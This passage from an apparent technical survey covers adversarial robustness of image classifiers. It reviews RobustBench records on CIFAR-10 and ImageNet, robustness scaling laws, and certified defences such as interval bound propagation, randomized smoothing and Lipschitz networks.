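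The training recipes also changed between those models, so the data can't explain all of the improvement. Wu and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison by changing only the mix of real and generated pictures. Under a 40-step PGD attack, their transformer kept 56.85% accuracy when trained on the original pictures alone, 73.56% when trained on generated pictures alone, and 73.77% with the best mix, nine generated pictures to one real one. Clean accuracy rose from 77.16% with no generated pictures to 94.40% with the best mix. Transformers overfit small datasets more readily than convolutional networks do, so a WideResNet would probably gain less than these 17 points.

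The generated images probably help because they add variety, even though the diffusion model learned from the same 50,000 pictures. A network that rarely trains on the same picture twice cannot memorise how to resist perturbations of particular pictures, so it has to learn a more general form of resistance.

The top adversarially robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench all use generated data. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) says this of all the top robust models on the leaderboard, but it is not true for ImageNet, which already has more than a million training images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 29 of the leaderboard's 30 robust ImageNet models as using no additional training data.

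*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) used a diffusion model's internal representations of images as an extra training signal for the classifier. This consistently improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and complemented the use of generated images.

### The record on CIFAR-10

The table shows some of the main steps in the CIFAR-10 record at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The accuracies come from RobustBench's leaderboard as of April 2026, and the success rates are calculated from the two accuracies.

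| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0% | 100% |
| Mądry's group, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 49.5% |
| TRADES, 2019 (budget 7.9/255) | 84.92% | 53.08% | 37.5% |
| Gowal's group, 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% | 25.5% |
| Wang's group, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 24.2% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21.3% |

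The attack succeeds against the best robust model about a fifth as often as against a standard model, and less than half as often as against the 2017 model. The attacks are white-box and the robust accuracies are the lowest anyone has found for each model, so the decline is much better established than the claims refuted in 2018 and 2020.

Progress has also slowed. Between 2021 and 2023, robust accuracy rose by 4.6 points, but the attack fooled the model on about 22.6% of all test pictures in both years. Nearly all of the gain came from pictures that the older model had got wrong even without an attack. In 2024, the share of pictures on which the attack fooled the model fell to 20.0%.

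### Has anything overtaken the leaders?

Bartoldson's model still led RobustBench in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists it first. But Bunzel points out that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The record may have stood for two years because progress has stalled, or only because researchers have stopped submitting models.

At least one model outside the leaderboard scores higher. The largest transformer of Wu and colleagues reached 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 1.26 points above Bartoldson's model, though one table in the paper gives 74.94%. Earlier robust transformers lagged far behind, with the best on RobustBench at 57.58%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of data. They trained their own model with 50 million generated pictures for 10,000 passes of 50,000 pictures each.

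The attack succeeds about as often against the transformer as against Bartoldson's model, on 21.7% and 21.3% of the pictures each classifies correctly when unaltered. The transformer set the new record because it classifies more unaltered pictures correctly (95.76%).

A defence that RobustBench does not accept could also score higher. RobustBench requires defences to have gradients that are generally not zero and to run without randomness or an internal optimisation loop. Croce and colleagues explain that defences which break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder. Other researchers would have to test such a defence with adaptive attacks before its score could count as a record.

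### Harder collections of images

Progress looks much weaker on CIFAR-100, which has as many training pictures as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of ten. The best CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench, also by Wang's group, has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy at 8/255. The attack therefore succeeds on 43.3% of the pictures the model otherwise classifies correctly, about twice the rate for the best CIFAR-10 model.

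Wu and colleagues raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 44.07%, but they raised clean accuracy more, to 82.45%. Their model gives more correct answers than the model it overtook, with or without an attack. But the attack's success rate is also higher, with 46.5% of the new model's correct answers becoming wrong under attack.

On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, the best model on RobustBench is a Swin-L, a large vision transformer, trained with a method called MIMIR. The model tables of Croce and colleagues list its clean accuracy as 78.62% and its robust accuracy as 59.68%, which gives an attack success rate of 24.1%. A robust network from 2019 had accuracies of 62.56% and 29.22%, for a success rate of 53.3%. These rates are not directly comparable with those for CIFAR-10 because the ImageNet budget is smaller. RobustBench also lists only submitted models, so a more robust ImageNet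 model may exist.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 62.3% for a robust Swin-L and 60.1% for a ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network. These are slightly higher than the models' RobustBench scores of 59.56% and 58.48%. The paper used a different random sample of 1,000 pictures, and chance can easily shift a result by two or three points in a sample that small.

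### Scaling laws and the plateau near 90%

Bigger networks, more data and better generators have all raised robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues tried to estimate how far they could raise it by fitting scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and training data. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million images, generated using seven generator settings of different quality.

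They measured quality by FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), a statistical distance between generated and real pictures, where zero would be perfect. Their main formula can be written as

loss = A / Nᵖ + B · (1 + FID)^q / Dʳ + E · (1 + FID)ˢ

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. The other seven symbols are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. The third depends on neither, so it is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. Poorer pictures raise the second and third terms, so no quantity of them can make up for their poor quality.

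The fitted formula predicts that the lowest achievable loss is 0.56 with images from one of the better generators (FID 1.76) and would be 0.48 with perfect images. After converting losses to accuracies, the group estimated that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. The formula also predicted the results for two generators that the group had left out of the fit.

The laws also suggest that a defender with more computing power should enlarge the network and the data at about the same rate. With 100 times as much computation, the network should be about 9 times as large and trained on about 11 times as many images. By this standard, Wang's group had used too large a network and too little data. Bartoldson's group used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. The record of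 73.71% came from a larger network and 500 million training examples.

Closing the gap between the record model and the plateau by scale alone looks hopeless. The group estimated that people classify about 90% of the attacked images correctly, and miss some of the others because those images no longer show their original class. Matching human accuracy would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect data. That is up to a billion times what the record model used, and would keep 25,000 of 2024's leading AI chips running for about 3,000 years.

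The estimate of 10³⁰ is much less secure than the fit itself, because it extends the curve about nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest training runs and assumes that the architecture and training method stay the same. The transformer of Wu and colleagues already departs from those assumptions. It was trained on as many examples as Bartoldson's record model, but only a sixth as many distinct pictures, of slightly lower quality, and still scored 1.26 points higher. That gain does not bring 90% within reach, but it suggests that better designs could reduce the compute needed. Better designs would not remove a limit on accuracy that comes from the attacked pictures themselves.

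### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually compare them with other robust models, which hides how much less accurate they are than standard models on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of all 186 robust models on RobustBench with that of standard models. The table gives the average shortfall in percentage points. The last column covers only the ten most robust models on each benchmark.

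| Benchmark | Behind the best standard model | Behind a standard model of the same or similar architecture | Ten most robust models, behind the best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 12.01 | 7.59 | 5.85 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 7.71 | 3.50 | 5.70 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 29.47 | 17.47 | 21.21 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 17.88 | 8.52 | 13.06 |

The best standard model on CIFAR-10 misclassifies 0.5% of unaltered images, while Bartoldson's robust model misclassifies 6.3%, more than twelve times as many.

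Neither comparison perfectly isolates the effect of adversarial training. The first column overstates the accuracy lost to it, because the best standard models often have other advantages, such as newer designs or pretraining on very large outside datasets. The second column is fairer, but about half of its matches use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. It can also understate the loss for recent CIFAR models, which were trained on millions of generated images that the standard models didn't use.

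Bunzel ranks the models by AutoAttack score and therefore names a MeanSparse model as the most robust on each of the four benchmarks. With the corrected scores, none of those four models ranks first. This hardly affects the averages, because MeanSparse barely changes clean accuracy.

Adversarial training's toll on clean accuracy has shrunk over time. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.56% clean accuracy, while those from 2024 averaged 77.35%. Researchers disagree about whether the loss could be eliminated. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that the trade-off is inherent, but others have since tried to reconcile the two goals. The experiments with generated images show that a shortage of data caused part of the early loss, because clean and robust accuracy rose together when the data improved.

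Another way to lose less clean accuracy is to combine a standard classifier with a robust one. MixedNUTS does this and has 95.19% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly above the standard model on RobustBench. Its robust accuracy is 69.71%, four percentage points below the record.

### Changes that the training did not include

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training. Two linear classifiers for CIFAR-10 pictures show why. Each has weights whose absolute values add up to 1. One spreads its weight evenly over all 3,072 inputs, while the other gives a weight of 0.01 to each of 100 inputs and zero to the rest.

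Suppose one classifier scores a 32×32 colour image by averaging all 3,072 of its input values, and a second averages only 100 of them. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can shift either score by 0.031. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 can shift the first score by only 0.009, but can shift the second by 0.05 by changing only the 100 inputs it uses. If an image's score is 0.04 from the decision threshold in both classifiers, both withstand the ℓ∞ attack, but the second fails against the ℓ2 attack. Training against ℓ∞ attacks alone therefore doesn't favour the first classifier over the second.

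RobustBench ranks ℓ∞ and ℓ2 robustness separately, and the leading groups train a separate model for each. How much protection carries over from one norm to another depends partly on the network. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) reports that, in models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, small changes to the architecture improved robustness to attacks in other norms even more than robustness to ℓ∞ attacks.

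Adversarially trained models can also fail on changes that no attacker has chosen. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The standard model classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three models trained against ℓ∞ attacks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case, since adversarial training helps on average across the benchmark's full range of corruptions, which also includes noise and blur.

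## Certified defences and what their guarantees cover

The robust accuracy of an adversarially trained model is measured by running attacks against it, so a stronger attack could lower the figure. A certified defence includes a method for proving that no adversarial example exists within the budget.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show the difference with a handwritten eight. They attacked a small network using PGD with 200 steps and ten random starts, changing each pixel by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network still gave the label "eight" to the worst image PGD found. An exhaustive search within the same limit found a version that the network labelled "two".

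Exhaustive methods either prove that an image is safe or produce a counterexample, but they are slow. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified networks, notes that deciding whether an image is safe is NP-complete for common network designs, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time as networks grow. Most certified defences therefore use conservative methods, which prove some images safe but give no answer for the rest, including some that are safe.

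### Pushing an interval through a layer

Interval bound propagation replaces each input number with the range of values an attacker could give it, then computes the range of every later number in the network. Take a toy network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and an attacker who may move each by up to 0.05. One layer computes

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others alone. Suppose the correct class then leads the wrong one by a margin of

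m = b − 2a − 0.1

Without an attack, a is 0.2, b is 1.0 and the margin is 0.5. Under attack, x₁ lies between 0.55 and 0.65, and x₂ between 0.35 and 0.45. The midpoint of a weighted sum's range is the sum computed at the midpoints of its inputs. Its half-width is the total of the input half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Here the input half-widths are 0.05 and the absolute weights are 1, so both sums have a half-width of 0.1, which puts a between 0.1 and 0.3 and b between 0.9 and 1.1. The margin is smallest when b is smallest and a is largest, which gives 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.2. Since this is above zero, no attack within the budget can change the label.

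With a budget of 0.1, the same steps put a between 0 and 0.4 and b between 0.8 and 1.2. The lower limit for the margin is now −0.1, so the proof fails. The network is still safe, though, because the attacker's best choice, x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.3, leaves a margin of 0.1. The calculation combined the smallest b, which requires a low x₁, with the largest a, which requires a high x₁, and no single input can meet both requirements. This overestimation builds up from layer to layer, and for an ordinary deep network the final ranges are usually too wide to prove anything.

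Gowal and colleagues dealt with this by training the network on the bounds. Their loss gives the correct class its lowest possible score and every other class its highest. They started with a budget of zero and raised it slowly, because training was otherwise unstable. Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. The bounds were tight on the trained network. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, intervals alone certified 31.56% of test images, and a much slower solver raised this only to 32.04%.

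Without such training, even a robust network can be almost impossible to certify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) ran a modern verifier on an adversarially trained network that kept 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds per image and certified none of the first ten.

Their own method, AD-CERT, combines the interval loss with a second term that trains the network to match the adversarially trained network's outputs on attacked images. Attacks underestimate the worst-case loss, while intervals overestimate it. Networks trained with tighter bounds than intervals consistently do worse. To explain this, Melis and colleagues cite Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and harder to minimise.

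### Certified and empirical accuracy at the same budget

AD-CERT allows a direct comparison because Melis and colleagues tested the same networks with both AutoAttack and a verifier. All the networks in the table have the same seven-layer design, and the budgets are measured in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. The zeros are estimates from the first ten images.

| Network | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
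|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The true robust accuracy of the AD-CERT network at 8/255 lies between 35.84% and 36.69%, so even an attack not yet invented could lower the upper figure by less than one percentage point. This guarantee comes with a loss of almost 20 points in clean accuracy and about 5 points in accuracy under AutoAttack.

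The best certified accuracy in their comparison at 8/255 is 40.39%, from SortNet, whose design limits how fast its output can change. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls such designs the unquestioned leaders at this budget. The adversarially trained record on RobustBench is 73.71%, about 33 points higher. Requiring a proof accounts for little of that gap, since the seven-layer network reached only 41.99% under attack even with adversarial training, and the record holder is a far larger network trained on generated images. Certified training has not yet matched those results at this budget, and nobody has certified the record model.

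### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid analysing the network's layers at all. They take any classifier f, the base classifier, and define a smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the class that f returns most often for x + noise

The noise changes every colour value by an independent random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Let p be the share of noisy copies that f assigns to the winning class. If p is above one half, g's answer stays the same for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

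R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. 90% of draws fall below about 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The formula assumes the worst case for f. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The defender knows only that f gives 90% of the original cloud the winning label, so the proof must allow for the other 10% lying wherever they would do the most harm. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst arrangement is a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with f assigning every copy beyond it to a rival class. In the direction of δ, the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.5, so the boundary must be 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64 away from the image for 10% of the copies to lie beyond it.

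If the attacker moves the image 0.5 towards this boundary, a distance of 0.14 remains, and Φ(0.14/0.5) or about 61% of the copies still get the original label. At 0.64 the image reaches the boundary and the vote is tied. In general, the winning class keeps at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

of the votes, and this stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier with the same p does at least as well as this worst case, so the guarantee holds for any f, however complicated.

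The formula assumes that all the losing votes went to one rival class. When several classes share them, a bound on the runner-up's share q gives a larger radius, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). Cohen and colleagues also proved that these vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius than this.

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 picture, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 28, more than 40 times the radius of 0.64. Smoothing turns classifiers' tolerance of random noise into a guarantee. The base classifier has to recognise very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on them. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. Their ImageNet classifier for a radius of 0.5 had 67% clean and 49% certified accuracy, while the one for a radius of 3.0 had 44% clean and 12% certified accuracy.

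### The cost of counting votes

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it. Cohen and colleagues first classified 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then another 100,000 to find a value that p almost certainly exceeds. They allowed at most a 0.1% chance that the certified radius for an image was too large. Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a single graphics card.

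The number of copies also limits the radius. If all 100 copies agree, the defender can be 99.9% sure only that p is above 0.933, which gives a radius of 1.5σ. If all 100,000 copies agree, the radius is about 3.8σ, so using a thousand times as many copies increases the largest possible radius by a factor of about 2.5.

Classifying an image without certifying it is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 copies. The program abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by moving an image to a point just inside the certified radius, where the vote is nearly tied. The smoothed classifier's true answer stays the same, but the program will often give no answer.

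### Diffusion models as denoisers

Training a classifier to classify noisy images limits its accuracy. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoided this training by placing a custom-trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The combination counts as the base classifier f, so the proof applies unchanged. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model. This achieved 71.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, compared with 33% for the custom denoiser and 57% for the best earlier method.

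The defence ran its diffusion model for a single step. The full process produces sharper pictures but adds new details that can turn the subject into something else. A single step gives a blurrier picture that a classifier labels correctly more often. Under heavy noise, the approach loses its advantage. At a radius of 3.0 it certified 13.1% of ImageNet images, while the best earlier method certified 23.4%.

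After further training on denoised images, the classifier reached a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 79.3% at a radius of 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5. The system handled 825 noisy copies a second, so the 100,000 needed for one certificate would take about two minutes.

DiffPure, a purification defence, also adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model. But its robust accuracy was measured by running attacks, and it fell as attackers computed better gradients. The smoothed classifier's guarantee comes from the vote over noisy copies of the image, so it holds however well an attacker can compute gradients.

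### Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant

A third method limits how fast a network's scores can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance r never moves its output by more than L × r. Suppose "pig" leads the next class by a margin M. A perturbation of ℓ2 length r can move the list of scores by at most L × r. It closes the gap fastest by lowering one score and raising the other equally, which reduces the lead by √2 times the distance moved. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

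r < M / (√2 · L)

For a network with L = 1 and a margin of 0.3, the certified radius is 0.21. Computing it takes one ordinary pass through the network, with no sampling.

A large margin is not evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant, L, is known and small. Brau and colleagues found that an ordinary network's margin of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 image fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 in the direction they tested, while a network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

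Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives an easy upper bound on L, the constant for the whole network, but this bound can be much too high. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But together they return the original input, so the true constant is 1, and using the product makes the certified radius a quarter of what it should be. With ten such pairs, the product would be over a million and the true constant still 1. The product is accurate only if every layer stretches the perturbation in the direction to which that layer is most sensitive, and this direction may differ from layer to layer.

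Orthogonal layers solve this problem because they only rotate or reflect their input, which preserves every distance. Each layer therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1, as does any sequence of them, so the product of their constants is exact. The nonlinear steps between them can still shrink differences, so the product may overestimate the constant of the whole network. Training must also produce large margins, since a network with a constant of 1 can still certify only tiny radii.

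### LipNeXt

Keeping layers orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation, and most earlier networks of this kind were small. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) scaled the approach to between one and two billion weights. Ordinary training adds a small correction to each weight matrix, which would stop it being orthogonal. LipNeXt instead multiplies the matrix by a small rotation, which keeps it orthogonal. It approximates the rotation to save time, then resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

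The network also needs a way to combine neighbouring pixels. Standard attention, the mechanism that transformers use, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Convolutions have one, but Hu and colleagues proved that, if the picture wraps round at its edges, a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only when it shifts the picture, with or without reversing the signs of its values. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and mixes them with the others through orthogonal matrices.

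The table compares LipNeXt with the smoothed classifiers. All radii are ℓ2 radii, and the LipNeXt figures for CIFAR-10 come from a model trained with generated images.

| Classifier | Images | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| Smoothing with a diffusion model | CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91.2% | 65.5% |
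| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothing with a diffusion model | ImageNet | 1.0 | 77.1% | 54.3% |

The best LipNeXt model trained without generated images certified 73.2% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 36/255 and had 85.0% clean accuracy. The two ImageNet results come from separate models, each trained for its own radius, so no single model achieved both 57.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0.

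Smoothing certifies many more images, and on CIFAR-10 it does so even at a larger radius. This is partly because Carlini and colleagues used off-the-shelf classifiers pretrained on larger image collections. LipNeXt is faster, and its guarantees are more certain. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) compared speeds on a related task, labelling every pixel of a street scene. Their Lipschitz network was about 600 times faster than smoothing, with comparable certificates.

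### Why 36/255 and 8/255 are not comparable

LipNeXt's 81.7% is higher than the adversarially trained record of 73.71%, but the two figures measure accuracy against very different attackers. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 allows a change of 36 steps to one colour value, 8 steps to each of 20 values, or 1 step to each of 1,296 values. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows 8 steps to every value, which gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, or 12 times the certified radius. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, or 43 times that radius.

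A certificate in one norm implies a weaker one in the other. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ change of 2/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.43. The smoothed classifier's certified accuracy of 65.5% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore also holds against every ℓ∞ attack at 2/255, slightly above AD-CERT's 65.08%. At 8/255 the conversion would require a radius of 1.74, and Carlini and colleagues certified only 35.5% of images at a radius of 1.0. Converting the other way loses even more. An ℓ∞ certificate for 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.03, because an ℓ2 attacker can put the whole change into one colour value.

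### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that a classifier's prediction won't change under any perturbation within a given radius, measured in a given norm. The prediction may change just outside that radius. For a linear classifier, smoothing certifies the exact distance to the decision boundary, so there is always an adversarial example just beyond the certified radius. Guaranteeing robustness to rotations or colour changes requires a different kind of certificate.

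A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the original prediction was right. If a network confidently labels a pig "airliner", the certificate guarantees only that it will give every nearby image the same label. Researchers exclude these cases from certified accuracy by using the test images' correct labels, but a user who receives a new image and a certificate has no correct label to check against. Wrong predictions are common. Even the more accurate version of LipNeXt misclassifies 43% of unaltered ImageNet images.

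### Can a later attack overturn a certificate?

Defenders accept these limits in exchange for a result that lasts. Cohen and colleagues describe certification as an escape from the "cat-and-mouse game" in which each new defence falls to the next attack, and the record of broken defences strongly supports their argument. A correct proof holds against every attack within the budget, including those that nobody has invented yet.

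Hu and colleagues object that smoothing can certify an image wrongly, and consider even a 0.1% chance of this unacceptable where security is critical. That chance can be made much smaller with little loss of radius. When 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, reducing it to one in a million lowers the largest certifiable radius only from about 3.8σ to 3.6σ. The need for thousands of passes through the classifier per image is a more serious obstacle.

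Software errors threaten the defenders' argument more, since a proof about exact numbers may fail for a program that rounds them. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable faults in the code of GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than the certificate allowed. A common way of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. LipNeXt avoids that estimate, but it trains with low-precision arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues caution that its guarantee therefore depends on the rounding throughout the process.

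## When a perturbation that fools a robust model also changes what people see

Perturbations that fool undefended models usually look like faint noise, so for them it is safe to assume that a picture keeps its true label everywhere within the budget. But perturbations that fool robust models often contain visible traces of another object, so a horse that the model labels "dog" may also look somewhat like a dog to a person. In such cases it is unfair to count the new label as the model's mistake.

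### Features that predict the label but break easily

The linear account of adversarial examples leaves open why networks learn weights that an attacker can exploit. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks learn those weights because they help with ordinary images. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

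E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

which means that on average it points towards the correct class. It is robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst change allowed:

E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A feature that is useful but not robustly useful is fragile, or "non-robust" in the paper's terms.

Suppose a toy image of a cat or a dog consists of two normally distributed numbers, called shape and speckle. Shape averages +1 in dogs and −1 in cats, with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign gives the right answer 84% of the time. Speckle averages only +0.2 in dogs and −0.2 in cats, but its standard deviation is 0.1, so its sign is right 98% of the time. An attacker who can move either number by 0.4 can lower the average dog's shape from 1 to 0.6, which still indicates a dog, or its speckle from 0.2 to −0.2, which indicates a cat. Ordinary training rewards only correct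 predictions on unaltered images, so it favours speckle.

Ilyas and colleagues relabelled CIFAR-10 to show that real image collections contain such features. They perturbed each training picture slightly until an undefended network assigned it to a class they had chosen, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the results look like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. Yet when the classes were chosen at random, a new network trained only on these pictures correctly classified 63.3% of the unaltered test pictures, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. When all pictures of one class instead received the same new label, so that relying on their visible contents would give wrong answers on the test pictures, the network still scored 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have carried information that also predicts the labels of ordinary photographs.

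Some adversarial examples have a different cause. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that fool a network but do not help a new one learn to classify. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", or blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile features are, arguing that truly useful ones should also let a network learn good general representations. These objections limit how much the theory explains, but the relabelling result requires only that some perturbations carry predictive features.

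### Why a robust model's gradients look like objects

In the toy example, the best classifier for unaltered images weights each number by its average divided by its variance. Shape gets a weight of 1/1 = 1 and speckle gets 0.2/0.01 = 20. The gradient therefore points almost entirely towards speckle, so an attacker who follows it adds what looks like noise.

Ilyas and colleagues worked out how training against ℓ2 attacks changes a classifier of this kind. It leaves the averages alone but treats each number as more variable than it is. If the true variance is v, the robust classifier uses

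v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

where λ falls as the attacker's budget grows. With λ = 1, the variance for shape rises from 1 to 2.62 and the variance for speckle rises from 0.01 to 1.11. The weights become 0.38 for shape and 0.18 for speckle. An attacker who follows the new gradient mainly changes the animal's shape, which a person can see.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers a related explanation for deep networks. Natural photographs are a small fraction of all possible arrays of pixels. Some small changes to a photograph produce another plausible photograph, while others, such as adding speckle, do not. Robust training discourages sensitivity to any small change, but a network would lose accuracy if it ignored the plausible changes, because they distinguish one class from another. It can ignore the implausible ones with little loss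 of accuracy.

The group trained CIFAR-10 networks with increasing emphasis on robustness. The networks first became less sensitive to implausible changes, while their sensitivity to plausible ones stayed about the same. Their gradients also became more like those of a diffusion model, which point toward more realistic images. The group has not rigorously proved that robust training must work this way, but it saw the same pattern with three training methods.

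Other results suggest that the link between robustness and object-like gradients is general. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found such gradients in smoothed classifiers too. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks to have them and found that this made the networks more robust.

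### Drawing pictures with a classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used these gradients to generate images in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. They started from a blurry random pattern of colours and ran PGD on a robust classifier to raise the score of a chosen class. This produced recognisable animals and objects, although they had trained the classifier only to label pictures. When they started from photographs, the same procedure turned horses into zebras and apples into oranges. Kaur and colleagues note that with an undefended network, the procedure generally gives only a grainy version of the starting picture.

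These images show which way the gradients point, but not that a small step in that direction is enough to change what people see. Santurkar and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifier against attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and generated images with a budget of 30, sixty times as large. For ImageNet, the two budgets were 3 and 40. A perturbation within the training budget covers only a small part of that distance, so it may fool the model while adding no more than a hint of the new class to the image.

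A robust model can rely on visible features outside the object. One classifier trained to tell horses from zebras under ℓ∞ attacks seemed to associate horses with blue sky, and changing images along its gradient did not produce plausible horses.

### The pictures that fooled the best CIFAR-10 model

Bartoldson and colleagues tested how often such perturbations change a person's answer. Their record model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of the team labelled all of these attacked pictures, marked each answer as low or high confidence, and labelled the unaltered versions. GPT-4 labelled the attacked pictures as a fourth rater. The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 pictures were valid and 727 invalid.

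In 39% of the invalid pictures, or about 280, the model and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer. The published examples include a cat that now looks like a bird and a horse that now looks like a dog. In others, the raters saw no clear object.

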